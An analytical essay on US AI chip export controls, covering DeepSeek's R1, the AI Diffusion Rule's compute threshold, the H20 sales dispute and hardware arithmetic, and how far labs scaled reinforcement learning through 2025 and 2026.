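Much of V3's efficiency was ordinary progress. Lin and Heim estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. They describe V3 as a GPT-4-level model, and it came out 21 months after GPT-4, so on that trend it should have needed about a sixth of the compute. If GPT-4 took 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the growth from GPT-3 suggests, a comparable model in December 2024 should have needed 2.6 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is within that range. Keeping up with the trend is impressive for a company with a small cluster, but it does not show that scarcity made DeepSeek's engineers unusually efficient. American developers could also use the same methods with far more chips.

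This reply creates a problem for supporters of the controls, because if costs fall that fast, a developer with few chips can soon reach a fixed capability. Heim accepts this in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded shortly before R1's release, and says policymakers have to deal with any given capability becoming easier to obtain. Controls could then preserve a lead over China, but they could not permanently stop it from reaching a particular level of capability.

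The RL run is better evidence of a gap in the controls, because no realistic limit on shipments would stop a large company from finding 512 chips for eight days. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so other developers could skip the expensive pre-training stage and start from a model that already reasoned well.

But R1 isn't evidence that controls on pre-training hardware fail, because such controls had hardly been tried. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule did not ban. Lin and Heim argue that if the rules had been effective from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use the much slower H20, which would have made the run harder, though probably not impossible.

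### The argument that controls act late

Heim and Lin draw the opposite lesson from the same model. They say DeepSeek used chips it had acquired before the rules tightened, and that controls reduce a country's supply gradually. The shortage should first limit how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve.

DeepSeek's disclosures fit the claim about older chips, though they do not prove when it bought them. The company names only A100s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2022, and H800s, which it could sell for about a year longer. Lin and Heim refer to a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100s, while Heim mentions a reported 20,000 in the ChinaTalk interview. Even with 10,000, DeepSeek could probably have trained V3 without buying any chips after the first controls. The 2022 rule covered the A100, which means the chip can do at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations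 per second, so 10,000 of them have about 1.5 times the arithmetic capacity of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. They would have lost some of that advantage because they lack the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up training.

The claim about delay is harder to assess. Heim told ChinaTalk that systems at the time used around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still obtain, but that future ones might need millions. R1 is consistent with that forecast, but also with many others. Supporters of the controls could explain any Chinese success in early 2025 by saying that their effect was still to come, so supporting the claim requires evidence of an actual shortage.

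The best evidence that a shortage of chips limited DeepSeek's experiments is a remark by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom Lin and Heim quote as calling "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. The R1 paper gives little support for this. It says that DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. DeepSeek's use of A100s for preparatory work might mean that H800s were scarce, or that older chips were good enough for a smaller model.

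Deployment should be a more sensitive test, because reasoning models use so much inference. Heim gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten. Each answer occupies the chips ten times as long, so a company that could have served 10 million users might manage only 1 million. Fewer users bring in less revenue and data, leaving the company less to spend on its next model.

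The early signs were mixed. In the same interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said renting a GPU was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, and that large Chinese technology companies other than ByteDance had not increased their spending on AI infrastructure as American ones had. A serious shortage would normally push rental prices up. Miller thought either China had enough chips or demand was weaker than expected. DeepSeek then offered R1 at about 4% of o1's price, an odd choice for a company without enough chips to serve its users, although Lin and Heim note that its profit margins may have been thin.

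As of January 2025, the controls had not prevented R1 or yet caused a visible shortage of inference capacity. Whether they could still hold China back depended largely on how far developers would scale RL. Matching the GPU-hours of V3's pre-training would have taken 26 times as many as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero's RL, or about seven months on 512 H800s. A limit on chips would affect an RL run of that size too.

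### The 10²⁶ threshold

Within days of R1's release, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that used total training compute to identify dangerous models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip licensing requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for allies and smaller purchases. It also created the first export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, and BIS would presume denial for most destinations. BIS later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

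BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research on how performance depends on parameters, data and compute. It said that developers set a fixed compute budget before training starts, and that producing advanced weights takes thousands of chips and several months or more, which is a good description of pre-training. BIS also said it would consider better measures if they became available. It exempted open models because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule would not restrict their publication.

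Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, called the regulation "misguided" in a public comment on *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. R1 suggests one objection to the compute threshold, that it assumes capability comes mainly from pre-training. V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold's 10²⁶ operations. RL then doubled its AIME score relative to the ordinary chat version and brought it level with o1, while adding perhaps half a percent to the operation count. The rule would have exempted R1 anyway because DeepSeek published its weights, but a closed model with the same training would also have been far below the threshold. The count also excludes inference, so it misses whatever a model gains by thinking for longer or making a thousand attempts.

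BIS's definition of training operations includes later training such as fine-tuning and excludes only the collection and curation of training data. RL updates would therefore count towards the 10²⁶ threshold. It is less clear whether rollouts would count, because they are training data that the model generates for itself, and a developer might argue that the exclusion covers them.

The allowances in the rule were a bigger weakness. A company could take an open model of any size, train it further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations (or 25% of the original training, if that was more), keep the result closed and export it without a licence. By the simple counting rule, 2 × 10²⁵ operations is over 250 times the most that R1-Zero's RL could have used if every attempt had run to maximum length. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, shows a similar allowance for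 approved data-centre operators, who could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of its original training operations.

The same assumption affected the chip limits. In most countries outside China and other restricted destinations, a single buyer could import chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year without a licence. BIS described this quantity as well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The 2,048 H800s that pre-trained V3 total 32.4 million TPP, just over the limit. The 512 that trained R1-Zero total 8.1 million, so one buyer could have imported three such clusters in a year without a licence.

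## 2025: The H20 dispute and the hardware that reinforcement learning needs

By April 2025, three Chinese technology companies had ordered about $16 billion of H20s. The H20's arithmetic is slow enough to stay under the 2023 limits, but its fast memory helps in generating rollouts. The US government stopped the sales in April, let them resume in July and announced in August that it would take 15% of the revenue. How much these decisions mattered for frontier AI depends on how much of an RL run an H20 can do well.

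### Arithmetic-limited and bandwidth-limited work

To process tokens, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates the two times separately:

- arithmetic time = operations / peak arithmetic rate
- memory time = bytes moved / memory bandwidth

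A chip can usually do arithmetic and read data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Work is arithmetic-limited if the arithmetic takes longer and bandwidth-limited if the reading does.

Whether reading the weights or doing the arithmetic takes longer depends mainly on how many tokens share each reading. In 16-bit arithmetic, a weight takes up 2 bytes, and applying it to one token takes 2 FLOP. A chip that applies each weight it reads to 100 tokens therefore does 100 FLOP per byte. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its break-even point is 295 tokens per reading. With fewer tokens, some of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. The H20 can do 148 trillion operations and read 4.0 trillion bytes a second, so its break-even point is only 37 tokens.

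Nvidia advertises twice that arithmetic rate for the H100, but only for sparse data. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists rates without sparsity of 989.5 trillion operations per second for the H800 and 148 trillion for the H20. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate and 119% of its memory bandwidth.

Pre-training is far above the break-even point on either chip. In an example from the textbook, 128 chips share a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each chip processes about 16,000 tokens per step. Reading the weights takes very little of each step's time, and the rest goes to arithmetic and exchanging results between chips. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, so its weakness in pre-training is its slower arithmetic.

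A model generates text in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens together because they are all available at the start, so prefill is usually arithmetic-limited. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce one token of a single answer, the chip has to read all the weights, so operators run many answers in a batch and get a token for each from one reading.

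During decoding, the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token of an answer. Each answer has its own cache, which the chip reads again for every new token, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache reading per answer. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala points out that with long texts the caches can take up more memory than the weights, which also limits how many answers fit on a chip.

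### Where the H20's advantage ends

Pre-training is the simplest case, because training time depends on the 6.7-fold difference in arithmetic rate. DeepSeek-V3's 54-day run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s at equal utilisation.

The 16-bit weights of a model with 8 billion parameters occupy 16 GB. During generation, an H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read them, and an H20 needs at least 4.0. Each answer in the batch adds 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic on the H100 and 0.108 on the H20. The table shows the time each chip needs to add one token to every answer, leaving out the caches for now.

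| Answers in the batch | H100 (ms) | H20 (ms) | H20 time relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| 44 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| 256 | 4.8 | 27.7 | 5.8 |
| 512 | 8.3 | 55.4 | 6.7 |

The H20 is faster when generating up to about 44 answers at once. Its output stops growing at around 9,250 tokens a second, while the H100's keeps rising to about 62,000. Both chips are slower in real systems because they also lose time to network transfers and to fixed delays at the start of each operation, as Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains.

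In 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Advocates of a ban repeated the figure in 2025, often without saying when it applies. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the claim is plausible when memory bandwidth limits speed, but it is wrong for large batches of short answers.

Long answers favor the H20 because their caches fill the memory before the batch is large enough for the H100's faster arithmetic to matter. If the cache takes 0.15 MB per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size, an answer that has reached 16,000 tokens needs 2.4 GB. After loading the weights, an H100 has room for 26 such answers and an H20, which has more memory, has room for 33. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory, so the H20 produces about 25% more tokens in the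 same time.

A smaller cache reverses this. Somala notes that the attention method in DeepSeek's models shrinks the cache by over 90%. With a tenth of the cache, ten times as many answers fit in memory at once, and arithmetic becomes the limit on the H20's decoding speed. The H100 then leads by about 20%, even before counting the arithmetic of attention.

Measurements on DeepSeek's models agree with the general pattern. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs R1 on H20s. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, a server with eight H20s processed 16,500 prompt tokens per second or generated 5,700 new tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that eight H100s processed 50,300 and generated 17,400 when running V3, which has the same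 design as R1. The H100 was about three times as fast in both phases. The comparison isn't controlled, because the software and the permitted delays differed and the H100 generation test simulated one of its speed-ups.

Ant Group's tests also show that the H20's bottleneck shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic as the batch grows. The company's software has the model guess a few tokens ahead and then check the guesses together, which uses spare arithmetic capacity to read the weights from memory less often. Guessing further ahead raised output by 21% when each chip handled one answer, but lowered it by 18% with 32 answers, because the H20 had no spare arithmetic capacity left.

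At the other extreme, the H20's slow arithmetic hardly affects the speed a single user gets. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server with a 141 GB version of the H20 generated 271 tokens a second for one request, compared with 384 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic rate in the number formats used, but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth.

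### What an RL run asks of its chips

An RL step combines these kinds of work. Generating rollouts is mostly decoding, with some prefill. Scoring them may need only ordinary processors if a program checks the answers. Updating the model resembles pre-training because the rollouts are already complete, so the chip can process all their tokens together.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports how long these parts took when training an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software on 32 H800s. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54% and updates 23%. Most of the rest went on starting the isolated environments in which the model runs its code. When some environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and a faster accelerator would have done little to reduce that delay. Scoring needed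 few accelerators. In a run with a learned reward model, the four H800s reserved for scoring were busy only 7.4% of the time.

These proportions give a rough estimate for the H20. The H800 has the same arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth as the H100, so updates should take 6.7 times as long on H20s, while the environments take the same time. The change in generation time depends on the task. The table compares equal numbers of H20s and H800s in each role, with the time for a step on H800s set to 1. It uses Gao and colleagues' proportions throughout, although longer answers would increase generation's share.

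| Type of rollout | Generation time on H20s | Whole step on H20s | Step with H20s generating and H800s updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers that fill the memory | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 128 short answers per chip | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Agent tasks with many turns | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

Even with the most favourable rollouts, the updates make a step on H20s alone take more than twice as long. Moving the updates to H800s removes that slowdown.

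The 5.7 figure for agent tasks comes from another experiment by Gao and colleagues, which compared six H20s with two H800s at about the same total cost. One task was a game lasting 20 to 100 turns. The model has to process new observations on top of a growing history after every turn, so prefill dominates, and the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The other task was mathematics with few turns and long reasoning, and the H20s took between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time.

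In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the cost per token in RL on mathematics, using rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. Rollouts cost 2.72 times as much on H800s as on H20s, while updates cost 3.12 times as much on H20s as on H800s. We can calculate the relative speed per chip by adjusting these results for the rental prices, and Gao and colleagues' results for the three-to-one ratio of chips.

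| Work | H20 speed per chip (H800 = 1) | H20 speed per dollar (H800 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics rollouts (Yan and colleagues) | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics rollouts (Gao and colleagues) | 0.42–0.68 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Many-turn game, worst case (Gao and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Model updates (Yan and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The H20 was slower per chip in every case, and its advantage in RL was its lower price. This matters for export controls because a company short of money should compare chips by performance per dollar, while a company that can import only a limited number should compare them by performance per chip. Yan and colleagues may also make the H20 look somewhat better than it is. They treat five H20s as equal to one H800 in arithmetic speed, but the usual figures put the ratio at 6.7, so their H800 may have been a slower version.

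Combining the two types of chip worked better than using either alone. Yan and colleagues compared 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each, all at roughly the same cost. The mixture cut RL training time by a factor of 1.49 to 2.67. Zhong and colleagues moved the rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model from H800s to 32 H20s in another data centre and got 23–31% more throughput for the same hardware cost.

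They also describe a feature of RL that suits the H20. Some rollouts are much longer than others, so only a few are still running near the end of the generation stage. Even if the batch began with hundreds of answers, it is then too small to use much of a fast chip's arithmetic capacity.

### The case for a ban

Somala, who had worked for the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued in March 2025 that reasoning models, AI agents and automated research all use inference to improve capabilities. Reasoning models also generate training data for their successors. A country with many inference chips could therefore improve its models as well as serve more users.

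He put the delay before controls take effect at one to two years, and expected it to be longer for inference chips, because an older chip with good memory bandwidth stays useful for inference after it has become too slow for pre-training. If the United States waited until inference was clearly decisive, China would already have a large stock of these chips. His expectation of a longer delay fits the hardware arithmetic well, and LMSYS found H20s still widely deployed in August 2026.

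Another of Somala's calculations is much weaker. He writes that China could run twice as much inference as the United States if controls left it with a fifteenth of the hardware but its models were 30 times as efficient. The efficiency figure is based on R1's price, which was about 27 times lower than o1's, and a company's prices are a poor guide to how much inference its chips can run.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a more detailed case in April. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed $16 billion in orders, which came to 1.3 million H20s at about $12,000 each, enough to more than double China's stock. The institute also argued that Nvidia could sell everything it could make, so every H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have supplied American buyers.

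It described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis. The order did contain over six times as many chips. If all of Colossus's chips were H100s, though, the order had almost exactly the same total arithmetic rate and about eight times the memory bandwidth. The order was therefore equivalent to one very large American cluster for pre-training and to several for generating long rollouts.

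The institute's legal argument relied on an existing rule that prohibits exporting such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer". The rule defines this as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that limit and would fit easily in the space. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to split their order into almost 500 clusters. The calculation uses the H20's faster 32-bit mode, which performs 74 trillion operations per second. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion, the limit would be about 4,500 chips, which makes little difference to an order of this size.

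The evidence that a buyer had already broken the rule was less direct. Tencent's public instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s. Training that model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3, and would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s. The institute thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. But the instructions cover only fine-tuning, so Tencent may have pre-trained the model on other chips.

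For the longer term, the institute suggested two ways to control inference chips. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory, a component that already needed a licence when sold separately. Or it could add memory bandwidth, the property that makes the H20 useful for rollouts, as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density. The second option would be easier to adjust.

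### April to September 2025

In April the US government began requiring a licence to export H20s to China, which halted sales. Nvidia disclosed that the government had cited the supercomputer rule, according to a note the Institute for Progress added to its article.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) wrote in June that the ban had severely reduced China's inference capacity and deprived it of millions of chips. They expected Chinese developers to generate fewer rollouts and test ideas more slowly, though not immediately, because RL runs that year still used only tens of thousands of chips. They also reported that DeepSeek was saving compute by serving users at only about 20 tokens a second, so that it could fit as many answers as possible in each batch. The H800 processes large batches efficiently, but the H20 compares worst with it on that kind of work.

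The government reversed its decision in July. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Nvidia's competitor AMD received permission to resume sales of its MI308 chip for China.

In August the government announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales, or $2.4 billion on orders of $16 billion. The charge would have done little to discourage buyers. If Nvidia had passed all of it on to them, the H20's price would have risen by about 18%, and its performance per dollar in Yan and colleagues' rollouts would have fallen from 2.7 times the H800's to no less than 2.3 times.

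China then warned its own companies against buying American chips, Becher reports. In September, readers discussing dworks's post *Alibaba's new AI chip* on a technology forum cited a *Financial Times* report that the government had told technology companies to cancel their orders for Nvidia's AI chips and place no new ones. Within six months, the United States and China had each tried to stop the trade while the other was prepared to allow it.

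### Would sales keep China dependent?

The main argument for selling H20s was that they would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2023 that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, as long as it held back the most advanced ones. Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers who use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would have to rewrite and retest much of their software to switch to another company's chips. Each sale also brings Nvidia revenue that Huawei might otherwise spend on developing its next chip.

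Buyers' behaviour supports the first part of this argument. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, over five times the H20's rate, but with 80% of the H20's memory bandwidth. Chinese cloud companies still bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s, because most relied on CUDA and the H20 performed better in practice than domestic chips.

The argument about Huawei's revenue depends on whether Huawei had spare chips to sell. The Institute for Progress expected demand in China to far exceed what Huawei could make. If so, Huawei would have sold every chip it made in 2025 with or without competition from the H20, and a ban could at most have raised its prices. The argument gets stronger as Huawei's production grows. A ban might also persuade customers to commit to Huawei's software early, which could matter more than one year's sales.

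Dependence is useful to the United States only if it lasts, and both governments weakened it. The April decision showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their supply without warning, and the July decision could not undo that. Beijing's instructions then gave them another reason to switch, whatever they thought of the H20. The benefits of dependence would also build up over many years, while 1.3 million chips would have added to China's compute almost immediately. The argument for dependence is therefore weaker if the next few years of AI development will be decisive than if the competition will be long.

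### Could an H20 cluster produce a frontier model?

The other reply to the ban's supporters is that RL needs a good base model to start from, and an inference chip cannot by itself produce a frontier base model. The measurements largely support this for clusters of ordinary size. Yan and colleagues found that large numbers of H20s performed even worse at updates than their arithmetic rate implies, because the work did not divide efficiently among so many chips. This argument does not apply to the H200, which the United States later allowed Nvidia to sell to China and which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

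But the companies that ordered H20s did not have to rely on them alone. A company with A100s, A800s or H800s from before the rules tightened can pre-train a model on those chips or start from an open one, then use the older chips for the updates and H20s for the rollouts. The H20 gave the best value for rollouts in the experiments with mixed clusters. Buying H20s can also indirectly increase the hardware available for pre-training, because it frees H800s that would otherwise generate rollouts.

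Enough H20s could also make up for each chip's slow arithmetic. A third of the 2025 order would have been about 440,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models, in about 50 days. Keeping that many chips working together on one run would be very hard, so utilisation would probably be much lower. Even at 10%, though, the run would take less than six months.

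## 2025: How far reinforcement learning was scaled and what it bought

The more RL a developer does, the more it gains from chips that generate rollouts cheaply. At the start of 2025, the published amounts of RL were still small. DeepSeek had used only 3.75% as many GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL as for pre-training. By July, xAI was describing an RL run on the scale of pre-training, and in 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding software, went beyond that. Scores kept rising, but each improvement required multiplying RL compute, and researchers disagreed about how long developers could afford to continue.

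### From a few percent to parity

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning (RL), and that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes him and estimates how much compute was used for RL in several models.

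Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100-hours for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At 30% utilisation, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute Meta used to pre-train the original model. Microsoft's RL run for Phi-4-reasoning was far smaller, with 90 steps of 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. If the average attempt was 10,000 tokens long, the run produced about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of its pre-training compute. But before RL, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their totals therefore exclude the RL compute that DeepSeek and OpenAI had used to train those models.

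OpenAI (2025) said when it released o3 in April that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at inference another tenfold and still saw clear gains. It gave no absolute amount. The training figure almost certainly refers to RL alone. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 used a ten-thousandth of o3's training compute but already solved about 25% of AIME problems, which would be very unlikely if the chart included pre-training.

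Epoch AI expected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training runs (over 10²⁶ FLOP) within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. The forecast relied partly on an estimate that R1's RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of its pre-training compute, which DeepSeek's GPU-hours later ruled out. Tenfold growth every four months would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months from that estimate, but would take 15 months from 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, the rough estimate for R1-Zero's RL.

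xAI reached parity with its own pre-training sooner than either date. It trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the RL as being "at pretraining scale". The company says it used over ten times as much compute as before and made the training six times as efficient. It also extended its checkable problems from mostly mathematics and code to many other subjects.

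R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying at the launch that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If RL grew tenfold to match an unchanged amount of pre-training, total compute rose only about 80%, from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training compute, so Musk was probably describing RL alone for the second step. That would agree with Palazzolo's report in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

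xAI also did not say whether it was comparing FLOP or GPU-hours, and the choice of unit could easily change the ratio by a factor of two.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) says that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for the model's predecessor, starting from the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL. That is 5.7 times the remaining 15%, but the 85% may include further next-token prediction on code, so RL's own share could be much lower.

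| Model | RL compute relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 3.75% of GPU-hours | Developer's figures |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 0.4% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 0.01% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o3 | Ten times o1's RL; share unpublished | OpenAI's statement |
| Grok 4 | About 100%, unit unstated | xAI's statement |
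| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, for all post-training | Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | At most about 570%, possibly including further next-token prediction | Cursor's statement |

A company can reach a high ratio with a small RL run if it starts from a small base model, but Grok 4's RL run was also large in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, which would pay for 250 million GPU-hours at $2 each. If half went to RL, the run used more than 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, and DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed about seven years to complete it. A limit on chips could therefore stop a run of that size even if it was too loose to have stopped R1-Zero.

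### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, while RL was growing, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the product of its largest pre-training run, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

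The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI explains the decline with a simplified example. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with a base model that cost $20 million. Tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling the $200 million pre-training would add $400 million, and Epoch AI thinks tripling post-training was at least as useful. It calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

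In the example, post-training costs 10% as much as the smaller model's pre-training. It would have to cost nine times as much as that pre-training for the total to match the larger model's $202 million. So the conclusion is safe if GPT-5's base model really took a tenth as much pre-training as GPT-4.5. If it took a third as much, the totals would be equal with RL at twice the cost of pre-training, a ratio not far above the one xAI described that summer.

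Evidence about the base model would help settle this. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they credit RL compute for the gains. That would make the gap in pre-training large. However, outside compute estimates for closed models are generally loose. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

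OpenAI didn't also apply RL to a model the size of GPT-4.5, and the lower cost of gains from RL doesn't explain why. Epoch AI suggests that the company lacked the time. Scaling RL takes many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and each experiment costs more on a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, which put OpenAI under pressure to release something.

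Chips were also scarce. Another hundredfold increase would have meant a pre-training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for such a run. Finishing in 90 days would take about 370,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. OpenAI would have had to take most of these GPUs from serving users and running experiments, which You told Transformer would be "pretty irresponsible".

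Epoch AI did not expect the decline in training compute to last. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Once post-training is a large part of the budget, tripling it takes almost as much compute as tripling the whole budget, so scaling post-training alone loses its main advantage. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good pre-training text or of good problems for RL could prevent this. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

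### A scaling law with a ceiling

Developers could not forecast the results of a larger RL run as they could for pre-training, because nobody had published an equivalent scaling law. Khatri and colleagues proposed one in October 2025. They plotted the share of problems a model solves against RL compute and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, and R is the pass rate the model has reached. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows how much of the gain a run achieves for two values of B.

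| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the gain, B = 1 | Share of the gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes 16 times as much compute if B is 1, and 4 times as much if B is 2. In both cases, using much more than 10 times C_mid adds very little.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could check. In a typical run, 64 chips generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, with 16 attempts at each.

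The researchers' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a maximum pass rate of 64.5%, and the actual rate levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual form for pre-training, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data. When the researchers left out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while the S-curve's did not change. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted maximum varied by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the researchers treat differences below 2 points as noise.

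These forecasts are good, but they cover only small increases in compute. The main one covers just a doubling, when the curve was already flattening. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Khatri and colleagues predicted the results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000, a factor of 2.8. A laboratory deciding whether to increase RL compute a hundredfold would be using the formula far outside the range tested.

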